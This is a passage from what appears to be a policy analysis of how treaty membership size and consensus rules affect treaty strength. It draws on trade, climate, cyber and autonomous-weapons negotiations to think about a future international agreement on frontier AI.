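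Bearce and colleagues found that the GATT increased trade between its members by about 20% when it had ten of them. By around 1964, when it had about 60, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO started with 98 members by their count and an effect of nearly 50%. By 2005, when it had about 148 members, that effect was also indistinguishable from zero. They attribute both declines to the need for consensus. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Governments also replaced forbidden tariffs with other barriers, and the members could not agree to ban those.

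The result is more robust for the WTO than for the GATT. Bearce and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that keeps pairs of countries that did not trade. In that version, the GATT had no measurable effect at any membership size, so there was no depth for a larger membership to reduce. The WTO's effect still disappeared, at somewhere between 125 and 135 members. In a third analysis, with other data and fewer controls, the GATT's effect shrank but never disappeared. Even in the main analysis, the estimated decline for the GATT was hardly larger than its standard error.

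A more basic difficulty is that the number of members in any given year is the same for every pair of countries, so the model cannot easily separate the effect of growing membership from other things that changed the value of membership. For example, tariffs were very high after the Second World War, so the first negotiators could make large, easy cuts that their successors could not repeat. Controlling for each country's overall trade in each year does not remove this problem. The estimates are also averages across pairs of members, so they could fall because newcomers gained little from joining, even if no founder became more protectionist.

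The Uruguay Round of trade talks, from 1986 to 1994, is also a clear case from the same period of a large group reaching a deeper agreement. It created the WTO with around a hundred members, extended the rules to services and intellectual property, and ended a losing party's ability to block a ruling on its own. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the United States and the European Community. So many states can reach a deep agreement by consensus if the most powerful ones insist on it. This is less encouraging for AI, because the states with that power are the ones whose companies the rules would restrict.

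### Do demanding treaties put states off?

Bernauer and colleagues asked instead whether states stay away from demanding treaties. The answer could be no even if treaties do get shallower as they grow. They examined 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to any country, and counted how many states had ratified each by 2006. They allowed for how long each treaty had been open and the kind of problem it addressed. They recorded whether each text contained particular provisions rather than measuring depth as one quantity.

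| Provision | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | no detectable effect |
| Enforcement | no detectable effect |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Secretariat of its own | −34% |

States seem to object more to precise obligations than to having their compliance checked. If the same held for AI, negotiators would gain more signatures by making the capability threshold vaguer than by giving up inspections. They would also have a strong reason to offer assistance to developing countries, since treaties that did so had more than seven times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties that did not. When Bernauer and colleagues added voting rules to the analysis, treaties that required unanimous decisions, and so gave each member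 a veto over later decisions, did not attract noticeably more members.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the finding about inspections. Bernauer and colleagues say that the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be too weak to discourage countries from joining, and they recorded only whether a provision existed, not how strong it was. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre that also does military work would be a much bigger step than reporting on emissions. The study also counts every ratification equally, so an AI treaty with 150 members would look like a success by this measure even if neither the United States nor China belonged to it.

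Other work suggests that deeper agreements tend to have both more enforcement and more escape clauses. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. States have little need for penalties when a treaty requires nothing difficult, but the more a state could save by cheating, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) studied 587 trade agreements and found that the deeper ones also gave members more ways to suspend their obligations temporarily, usually with conditions attached. Such escape clauses are another way to reconcile breadth with depth, but they suit trade better than catastrophic risks. A country can raise a tariff for two years and then lower it, but a temporary exemption from a limit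 on dangerous AI might last long enough for the accident the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Hard problems and weak texts

Comparing treaties can make breadth look more harmful than it is. A problem that threatens every country draws many governments into negotiations, but it may also be expensive to solve and give each of them a reason to let the others do the work. The result would be a large treaty with a weak text, even if the number of parties had not weakened it. Leaving out half of the states would then make the treaty smaller but just as weak.

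The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Some rules, such as common procedures for emergencies at sea, benefit everyone who follows them, and nobody gains by breaking them alone. A treaty made up of such rules can be precise and nearly universal, but that doesn't show that many states will make sacrifices. A ban on AI control of nuclear launch might be of this type. If so, its popularity would be little evidence of support for a limit on training.

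Bernauer and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by controlling for the subject of the treaty. Treaties about globally shared resources had about 45% fewer ratifications than those about domestic ones, as one would expect if states hope to benefit without joining. But they could study only treaties that negotiators had finished. If governments had already weakened the targets to persuade reluctant states to join, the targets that would have deterred the most states never reached the final text. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated how much specific targets deter states, and perhaps the effect of monitoring and enforcement. Their estimate for assistance may be too high, because negotiators are most likely to include aid in treaties they already expect rich and poor countries to join.

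*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, by contrast, examines cases where the subject stays the same while the membership changes. This avoids many of these problems, but the paper studies only two organisations. Bearce and colleagues accept that comparisons of treaties at the time of their creation have given the trade-off little support, but their claim is about what happens to a consensus body as it grows. A new AI treaty with many founding members might therefore start out reasonably deep and run into trouble later, when the members need to agree on revised thresholds or act on a violation.

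### When the lowest offer binds everyone

Laboratory experiments, usually public-goods games, can hold the problem fixed and change only the rule. Suppose five people have 20 tokens each, and every token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the five. A contributor gets back only 0.4 of each token, so a selfish player gives nothing, although all five would double their tokens if everyone gave everything.

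Suppose instead that each player proposes a contribution and the lowest proposal binds the whole group. For every token of the common contribution, each player gives up one token and gets two back. A player can safely propose all 20, because nobody has to contribute more than the lowest proposal, and a player who proposes less also loses contributions from the others. The lowest common denominator is then the maximum contribution.

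The rule does not help with a player who does not gain from the common contribution. Suppose one of the five gets only 0.1 tokens for each token in the pot. When everyone contributes one token, that player gets back only half a token, so it proposes zero and holds everyone to zero. This is a small example of Underdal's law. But if the group grows to twenty and the newcomers contribute on the same terms, the reluctant player gets back two tokens for each one it contributes and should also propose 20. Adding members has changed what the least willing one will accept, which the simple minimum model does not allow. This works only because the newcomers bring contributions of their own, as state 5 does in Gilligan's example. For a reluctant state that develops AI, a rival developer that agreed to stop would be such a newcomer, but a state with no AI development to stop would not.

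Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested a rule of this kind on volunteers who differed in what they stood to gain and lose. The volunteers cooperated more when they negotiated one commitment for everyone than when each made an individual pledge, roughly as countries do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The single commitment also did better than a negotiated package of commitments tailored to each person. Both results held whether or not the experimenters enforced the agreement.

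This is awkward for Gilligan's argument, which depends on tailoring obligations to each state. The results probably differ because the states in his model know one another's preferences and settle on the best package in the first round. Real negotiators who try to set a separate obligation for each party have many more things to disagree about, and each can plead special circumstances. A single obligation for everyone may be worse than the ideal set of separate ones but still better than what negotiators would agree on. This is an argument for a common threshold for AI, even where different thresholds would be more efficient.

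Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a danger that arrives suddenly. Groups of volunteers had to contribute enough between them to avoid a catastrophe. They nearly always cooperated when they knew exactly how much was enough, but cooperation collapsed when they did not. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference.

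For example, if a group needs exactly 150 tokens to prevent disaster and its members have promised 150, anyone who holds one back causes the disaster. If the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, holding back one token raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so members are tempted to keep it.

AI resembles the uncertain case. No one knows at what level of capability a system would become catastrophic, and developers may pass that level before anyone recognises it. Even if governments agreed on a precise red line, they would not know whether the danger begins at the line, well below it or well above it. A government under pressure from a rival could persuade itself that going slightly over the line would probably do no harm.

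Laboratory volunteers, who are often students, face the same temptation as states to leave the effort to others, and an experimenter can change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with a treaty. But volunteers play for small sums, have no voters or companies to answer to, and seldom differ in power as much as the United States and Barbados do. They also mainly want to earn money, whereas a government may accept a loss if its rival loses more. And when experimenters enforce an agreement, participants cannot repudiate it later, whereas the United States repudiated the Kyoto Protocol.

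## What happened in climate and internet negotiations?

Diplomats from nearly every state have negotiated on climate by consensus since 1995, and they have both tightened and loosened their texts. Internet negotiators have tried a majority vote, small expert groups and a forum open to all UN members. In both fields, as with frontier AI, strict rules would burden a minority of states the most.

### The voting rule that nobody adopted

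The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty, has nearly 200 parties, which meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). The convention required them to agree on rules of procedure by consensus at the first COP, in Berlin in 1995. They could not agree on draft rule 42, which covers voting. Oil exporters opposed majority votes on matters of substance, and many rich countries wanted consensus for decisions about money. The parties have applied the draft rules without rule 42 ever since, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31* explains, so they take most decisions by consensus.

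A state that benefits from this arrangement can help keep it in place, much as in Scharpf's joint-decision trap. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations at COP31 in November 2026, complained that "you also need consensus to change consensus", according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*.

Bowen was slightly too pessimistic, because the convention lets parties amend it by a three-quarters vote once they have exhausted efforts at consensus. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to allow votes as a last resort. But the parties also settle their agenda by consensus, and *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) notes that they put the proposal on hold again on the first day of COP31. Even if the amendment passed, it would bind only the states that ratified it, and the oil exporters could argue that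 the old practice still applied to them.

### Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. On average they had to emit about 5% less in 2008–2012 than in 1990, but the European Community had to cut by 8% and Japan by 6%, while Iceland could emit 10% more. Developing countries could join without a target, and nearly all did. Kyoto therefore had many members but few with binding targets, as in the tailored treaties that Gilligan's model favours. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus a 30% penalty, in the next period.

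The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In 1997 its Senate had resolved, 95 to 0, to oppose any treaty that limited American emissions without new commitments from developing countries. Canada was on course to far exceed its target and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, which spared it the penalty for missing the target. Japan and Russia refused targets for a second period, and the countries that accepted them produced only about 15% of global emissions. Some of the original targets were also less demanding than they looked. Russia promised only to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed.

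Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every party must submit a climate pledge every five years, but each decides what to promise and faces no penalty for failing to meet its pledge. The agreement covers far more of the world's emissions than the Kyoto Protocol did and requires much less of any one country.

Most of the loosening in the Paris Agreement came from the largest emitters, rather than from the extra members. The Obama administration wanted an agreement it could join without a Senate vote, which ruled out new binding targets for the United States. China and India had long refused international caps on their emissions. If these three countries had negotiated alone, they would very probably have chosen voluntary pledges too. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that one clause said developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide emission targets. They insisted on "should",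 and the French hosts made the change as a technical correction.

It is hard to determine how much Paris has changed behaviour. A draft from COP31, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), records that 167 parties had submitted new pledges by 18 November 2026. It puts expected warming at around 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. The lower figure depends on governments keeping promises that nobody enforces, and part of the drop would have happened without Paris because solar panels and batteries became cheaper.

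### How 1.5°C got into the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement also contains the clearest case in climate diplomacy of preferences driving a tighter limit. In 2010 governments adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C. Small island states wanted 1.5°C because many expected to lose much of their territory to the sea at 2°C. They instead won a formal review of whether the goal was strict enough. Scientists and negotiators met for the review between 2013 and 2015, and its final report concluded that 2°C was not a safe level. Saudi Arabia resisted attempts to have the parties endorse that finding.

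By the second week of the Paris talks, more than 100 states supported a 1.5°C limit on warming. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had spent months assembling the High Ambition Coalition, which brought together the European Union and dozens of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined during the second week, followed by Brazil. The coalition cut across the usual division between rich and developing countries, which made it harder for China, India or Saudi Arabia to present resistance as the developing world's position.

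Governments finally agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, both stricter goals than the one set in 2010. In return, the island states gave ground on liability and compensation, which the most vulnerable countries had wanted for years. At American insistence, the decision that accompanied the agreement ruled out using its article on climate damage as a basis for either.

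The reluctant states could have vetoed the stricter temperature goal. The most plausible reason they didn't is that it gave no individual state any new obligations. Saudi Arabia could accept a global goal without agreeing to produce less oil, since it still chose its own pledge.

The 1.5°C aim still had some effect. At the parties' request, the UN's scientific panel on climate change published a report on 1.5°C in 2018, which found that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050. Many governments then adopted that date as a national target. But the COP31 draft "expresses deep concern" that peak warming will probably exceed 1.5°C in the next few years. For AI, non-developer states might similarly win a strict common aim, such as never losing control of an advanced system, while developer states continue to set their own capability thresholds.

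### Fossil fuels from Glasgow to Antalya

Alden Meyer of the think tank E3G said in Mediafax's *Ultimul draft al summitului din Turcia privind clima* that final COP decisions left out fossil fuels for more than 25 years, mainly because Saudi Arabia objected. That changed at COP26 in Glasgow in 2021. A late draft called for phasing out coal power that lacked carbon capture. In the closing session India, with support from China, demanded "phase down" instead. Switzerland, the Marshall Islands and others protested but accepted the change rather than lose the rest of the deal.

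At COP27 in 2022, India proposed extending the phase-down of coal to all fossil fuels. Around 80 countries supported the idea, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and other producers opposed it, and the final text repeated the Glasgow wording on coal.

Over 100 countries arrived at COP28 in Dubai in 2023 wanting a phase-out of all fossil fuels. Haitham Al Ghais, the secretary general of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, wrote to its members during the talks, urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels. The final compromise called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", which is weaker than a phase-out but was the first such wording to cover oil and gas. The host, the United Arab Emirates, was a large producer and wanted a successful summit, which probably helped the countries reach agreement.

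Producers then resisted repeating the phrase, and the COP29 decisions in 2024 omitted it. At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for the transition, but the final document contained no firm commitment to move away from fossil fuels, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 in Türkiye seen as opportunity to revive climate action*. Brazil took up the roadmap as its own voluntary project.

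On 16 November 2026 the hosts of COP31, Turkey and Australia, released 144 paragraphs of proposals from the parties. Down To Earth's *COP31* reported that the draft was rejected by the Arab Group, Russia and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes India and China. Three days later Australia published a text half as long. Australia had removed a proposal "for accelerated action to phase out fossil fuels", according to Arab News' *COP31 draft climate deal removes mention of fossil fuels* (2026).

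Mediafax noted that the ten-page draft dated 2 a.m. on 22 November did not contain the words "fossil", "oil" or "coal". It began by recalling the "United Arab Emirates Consensus in its entirety", so a reader had to look up the Dubai text to find any mention of fossil fuels. Carbon capture, by contrast, had gained a goal of a billion tonnes by 2035. Goodfellow (2026) points out in *The COP We Need #7* that the Dubai agreement had covered fossil fuels and carbon capture in adjacent paragraphs.

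COP31 ended without a cover decision, the political text that usually sums up a summit. The closest text is the president's final proposal, UNFCCC's *Antalya Pact* (2026), published shortly before the closing session. According to Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #6*, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize objected, and the president declared that there was no agreement. Fletcher (2026), in *COP31 Climate Summit That Could Not Say ‘Fossil Fuels’*, also lists Tuvalu among the objectors. She calls COP31 the first COP since 2000 to end without a high-level decision, while European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says it was the first since 2009. They differ over how to count the 2009 Copenhagen summit, where the parties "took note" of a deal without adopting it.

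Accounts differ on who was responsible. European Parliament Research blames a group of OPEC members led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, for blocking the fossil-fuel wording, and says more than 130 parties refused to adopt a text without it. Outlook India's *COP31 Stalls* (2026) places India among those resisting. But Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the claim of 130 supporters did not hold up in closed meetings, because the African Group, the Arab Group and many other developing countries did not support a roadmap. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group, and rely on unnamed sources. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government can want the Dubai phrase repeated without wanting a roadmap attached.

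In *What really happened at COP31?*, Al Ghais argued that the oil producers had supported the pact and that others had walked away from it. He is right about who refused the final text. But according to Goodfellow, Bowen had said that Saudi Arabia insisted "these words must be out", and by the end they were. A state that gets its way during drafting doesn't need to veto the result. Officials from the Turkish presidency gave another account in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and that the EU had then objected over trade.

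The collapse fits poorly with the simplest version of Underdal's law, in which states that want strict rules never veto mild ones. The EU and the island states wanted to protect the Dubai wording, which remains in place whether or not a later COP repeats it. Their reversion point was therefore better than a new text that they thought would bury that wording. The Marshall Islands also objected to the new content. Its envoy, Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, said she could sleep well because she had not signed up to carbon capture.

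The parties at the summit still reached consensus on 36 agenda items, including adaptation and finance, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The mitigation work programme, the item that dealt most directly with cutting emissions, failed because Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

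### When the chair ignores an objection

Every party to the climate convention can object, but the chair decides whether an objection prevents consensus. At COP16 in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final agreements as far too weak. The chair, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one delegation a veto. She then declared the agreements adopted, and the other delegates applauded.

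The year before, in Copenhagen, about half a dozen states, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, had stopped the parties from adopting an accord that the United States, China and others had worked out. The outcomes differed partly because of the number of objectors, but also because of procedure. A small circle of leaders had written the Copenhagen accord and then presented it to everybody else, while Espinosa had spent months consulting widely, so few delegations in Cancún felt cheated.

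In 2012 the Qatari president of COP18 declared the Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period adopted over the protests of Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, which stood to lose surplus emission allowances. The three countries retaliated six months later by objecting to the agenda of one of the climate convention's standing bodies, which blocked its work for a full two-week session. In 2024 the Azerbaijani president of COP29 declared a finance goal of $300 billion a year adopted before India could speak against it.

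Declaring consensus over objections does not consistently favour strict limits. Presidents have overruled Bolivia, which wanted a more demanding agreement, India, which wanted more money for developing countries, and Russia, which wanted to keep allowances that would have weakened Kyoto. All three had few allies willing to object with them. No president has done the same to Saudi Arabia on fossil fuels, where Russia and several Arab states would probably object too. In Antalya the president could hardly have declared consensus over the objections of all 27 EU members.

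An AI treaty could get past an isolated spoiler this way, but probably not past the United States or China, which could still decline to ratify it.

### The vote in Dubai

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, held a conference in Dubai to revise a treaty from 1988, when few people used the internet. The agency's head, Hamadoun Touré, had promised that governments would decide by consensus rather than by vote.

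Governments disagreed mainly about whether the treaty should cover the internet. Russia, China and several Arab states drafted a proposal that would have given governments authority over internet addresses and over the networks on their territory. The United States and its allies feared that such rules would legitimise censorship and preferred to leave the internet to the companies and technical bodies that already ran it. The United States was also home to most of the largest internet companies, so its position was somewhat like that of a developer state in AI negotiations.

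Russia and its partners withdrew their proposal midway through the conference. The remaining proposals were milder: general articles on network security and spam, and a separate, non-binding resolution on the internet. One night the chairman asked delegates to raise their cards so he could gauge their views, then declared the resolution adopted. When Spain asked whether that had been a vote, he said it had not.

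The following evening Iran called for a formal vote on a sentence about states' right of access to international telecoms services. The sentence passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States said it would not sign the treaty, and the United Kingdom, Canada and others quickly took the same position. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference. The older treaty continued to govern relations between those 89 and the other 55.

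The majority had therefore dropped its strongest demands to keep the United States in, but the United States, which had the largest internet companies, stayed out anyway because of milder ones. The new articles mostly bound states that already wanted them. The same happens in the example with ten states that prefer 80 when a majority outvotes the developers.

The treaty would have been tighter for network operators, who would have faced more international rules, but its opponents expected it to loosen the limits on governments that censor their citizens. It could be just as unclear whether an AI treaty is tighter or looser overall, if states that want to restrain foreign companies also want fewer limits on what they do at home.

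### Small and large groups on cyber norms

The UN's work on state hacking allows a closer comparison, because groups of very different sizes wrote texts on the same subject. From 2004, the General Assembly set up a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, which worked by consensus. The earliest had 15 members and the later ones had 20 or 25, and all of them included the United States, Russia and China.

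A group of 20 experts agreed in 2015 on eleven voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in peacetime. The next group, with 25 members, failed in June 2017 because it could not agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks. The members disagreed in particular about self-defence, countermeasures against an attacker, and international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. Cuba's expert publicly rejected the draft, arguing that it would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, complained that some governments seemed to want to act without constraints. Western accounts also blamed Russia and China.

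In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two groups. Russia sponsored an open-ended working group that every member state could join, and the United States sponsored a group of 25 experts. Both finished in 2021, so their texts can be compared.

The large group reached consensus first, in March. Its members reaffirmed the eleven norms and the principle that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. With a pandemic under way, they also named medical facilities among the infrastructure that states should protect. But the final report left out humanitarian law, which earlier drafts had mentioned. The Swiss chairman, Jürg Lauber, moved contested points into a summary under his own name, which the states did not have to approve. Iran dissociated itself from parts of the report but did not block it.

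The 25 experts finished in May. They noted that humanitarian law applies in armed conflict and recalled its basic principles, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians. They also explained in some detail what each of the eleven norms requires. On these points the smaller group's text was more specific than the larger group's, although neither was binding.

Membership may explain these outcomes. Cuba was in the group that failed in 2017 and in the large group that omitted humanitarian law in 2021, but not in the group of 25 experts that included it. Russia and China were in all three. This fits the idea that broader participation weakened the wording by bringing in a few determined opponents. It does not prove it, because Russia and China may have let Cuba voice objections they shared, and both had reasons in 2021 to show that a new American administration could work with them.

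A second open-ended group reached consensus in July 2025, despite the war in Ukraine and poor relations between the major powers. It kept the eleven norms and agreed to set up a permanent forum, which will also decide by consensus. During its four years, it had created a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a crisis, which makes it easier for two governments to communicate if an attack leaves them unsure of each other's intentions. But the group left it to later talks to settle a checklist of practical steps for following the norms.

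Consensus among all UN members weakened new text more than existing text. No state managed to remove a norm that the small group had agreed in 2015, just as nobody has removed the Dubai wording on fossil fuels. The large groups also broadened support for the norms, because governments that had never been among the experts helped confirm them.

### Numbers or particular states?

| Body | Rule | Number of states | What tightened | What loosened |
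|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Consensus | 37 with targets | Binding targets with a penalty | No targets for developing states |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Consensus | Nearly 200 | Temperature aim | States choose their own pledges |
| COP28, 2023 | Consensus | Nearly 200 | First wording on oil and gas | "Phase-out" became "transitioning away" |
| COP31, 2026 | Consensus | Nearly 200 | No cover decision | No cover decision; the 2023 wording stands |
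| Dubai telecoms treaty, 2012 | Consensus promised, then a vote | 144 entitled to sign, 89 signed | General duties on security and spam | Proposal for state control of the internet withdrawn |
| Cyber experts, 2021 | Consensus | 25 | Humanitarian law; guidance on norms | No earlier norm |
| Open-ended cyber groups, 2021 and 2025 | Consensus | Open to all 193 UN members | Contact directory; permanent forum | Humanitarian law left out in 2021 |

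The number of parties to the climate convention barely changed between 2021 and 2026, so it cannot explain why the wording on fossil fuels advanced in Glasgow and Dubai but stalled in Antalya. The hosts, the price of energy and the determination of a few producers did change.

A smaller group would not necessarily have done better. In September 2023 the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and the United States, could agree only to phase down coal power plants that lack carbon capture. They agreed on nothing comparable for oil and gas. Three months later in Dubai, nearly 200 states, including all the G20 countries, accepted the transition away from fossil fuels. The comparison is imperfect, because the Dubai talks had to conclude a formal review of the Paris Agreement and had a host that needed a result. But the G20 already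 included the main objectors, so leaving out the island states reduced the pressure on those objectors and removed no important veto.

The number of countries taking part mattered more for the humanitarian-law wording, where opening the talks to everyone brought back a state that had rejected similar language before. The number of objectors also mattered, since a chair could overrule Bolivia alone but not a large bloc. In Paris, the large number of countries supporting the 1.5°C goal helped isolate its opponents, though American support probably mattered at least as much.

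If AI talks followed the climate pattern, the governments most likely to resist a strict limit would already be in a small forum of developer states, and adding non-developer states would put more pressure on those governments. If the talks followed the cyber pattern, one of the added states would block wording that the United States and China had been prepared to accept.

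## What happened when autonomous weapons were negotiated under two voting rules?

In the autumn of 2026, governments considered twice within four weeks whether to negotiate rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They did so first in a body that votes by majority and then in one that decides by consensus. Mostly the same states took part both times, so the two results come closer to isolating the effect of the voting rule than anything in the climate or cyber talks.

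### A majority vote in New York

The first decision came on 29 October, when the First Committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. All 193 member states discuss disarmament in this committee, and each has one vote. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The other 16 states did not vote.

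The resolution's supporters wanted the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols restricting particular kinds of weapon. It has 128 parties and five protocols, the latest from 2003. An "instrument" could be a sixth protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the wording did not commit the 163 states to a binding treaty.

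The committee had passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The earlier counts below come from the United Nations record of the 2023 meeting, Human Rights Watch (2024), and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
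| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Advance to negotiations on an instrument |

Support for the resolutions stayed at around 160 states as their requests became more demanding. India opposed the 2023 resolution but did not vote against the 2026 one. The United States, the world's strongest military power, voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one, which under majority voting reduced support by only one vote.

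### The expert report of September

The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind it would be. Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the task as producing a non-binding text that could lead to later negotiations. The group began its final session on 31 August 2026 with 30 hours of meeting time left.

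In OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean peace campaigner who attended the session describes delegates arguing over whether the text should refer to "the specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". An officer might program a drone to attack anyone who wears a khaki shirt and a backpack and carries a long object. Those people could count as a specific group even though the officer has not identified any of them, and some might be farmers with tools. Pakistan argued that, under the first wording, the definition would not cover weapons that choose their own victims in this way. Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined Pakistan in asking for the second wording, but the final text kept the first.

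The group also changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply just by fitting a machine with safety devices. The United States wanted the new order, with support from the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea. China sided with Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Brazil, who preferred the old one. The new order stayed, but Ireland and Norway won an additional sentence under which people must judge what measures the laws of war require and carry them out, however they exercise control.

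Delegates spent the last day behind closed doors and finished at about 3 a.m. on 5 September. All 128 parties accepted the result, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but said it left room for stronger action in November and that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

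### What states wanted in November

The parties would decide what came next at the review conference they hold every five years. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and producing a draft that year. They proposed no specific prohibitions. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, offered a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028.

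The United States proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. Russia also preferred voluntary guidelines and open-ended discussions, Løvold writes.

European governments were divided. France, Germany and Italy did not join the seven, but they were among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for agreeing binding rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The United Kingdom was more reserved. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised it for staying silent when those states declared an earlier draft ready for negotiation. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained when the full General Assembly voted in December 2024. These states are not leading AI powers, but they have reason to fear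 Russia and may not want to give up weapons that Russia would keep.

China has said it would support a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, thinks China is being deliberately ambiguous.

### The text weakens overnight

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled immediately because Russia blocked the agenda, objecting to the speaking rights of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. No other state backed Russia's demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which cites the German news agency DPA. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, sent delegates into private consultations rather than declare consensus over the objection,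 as the chair of the climate talks in Cancún had done when only Bolivia objected. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the conference never formally adopted its agenda and met informally all week.

A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week. The table shows what happened to it, according to Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

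| Time | What states would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October (Schialer's draft) | Negotiate | A draft protocol | Left to the negotiations |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" | Mainly clearer existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
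| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument | "Binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument | "Prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument | Not stated |

The states that wanted a treaty dropped the word "protocol" themselves to try to win over Russia and the United States, but this wasn't enough. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, and it also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". References to both were cut from the text in the last hour and a half.

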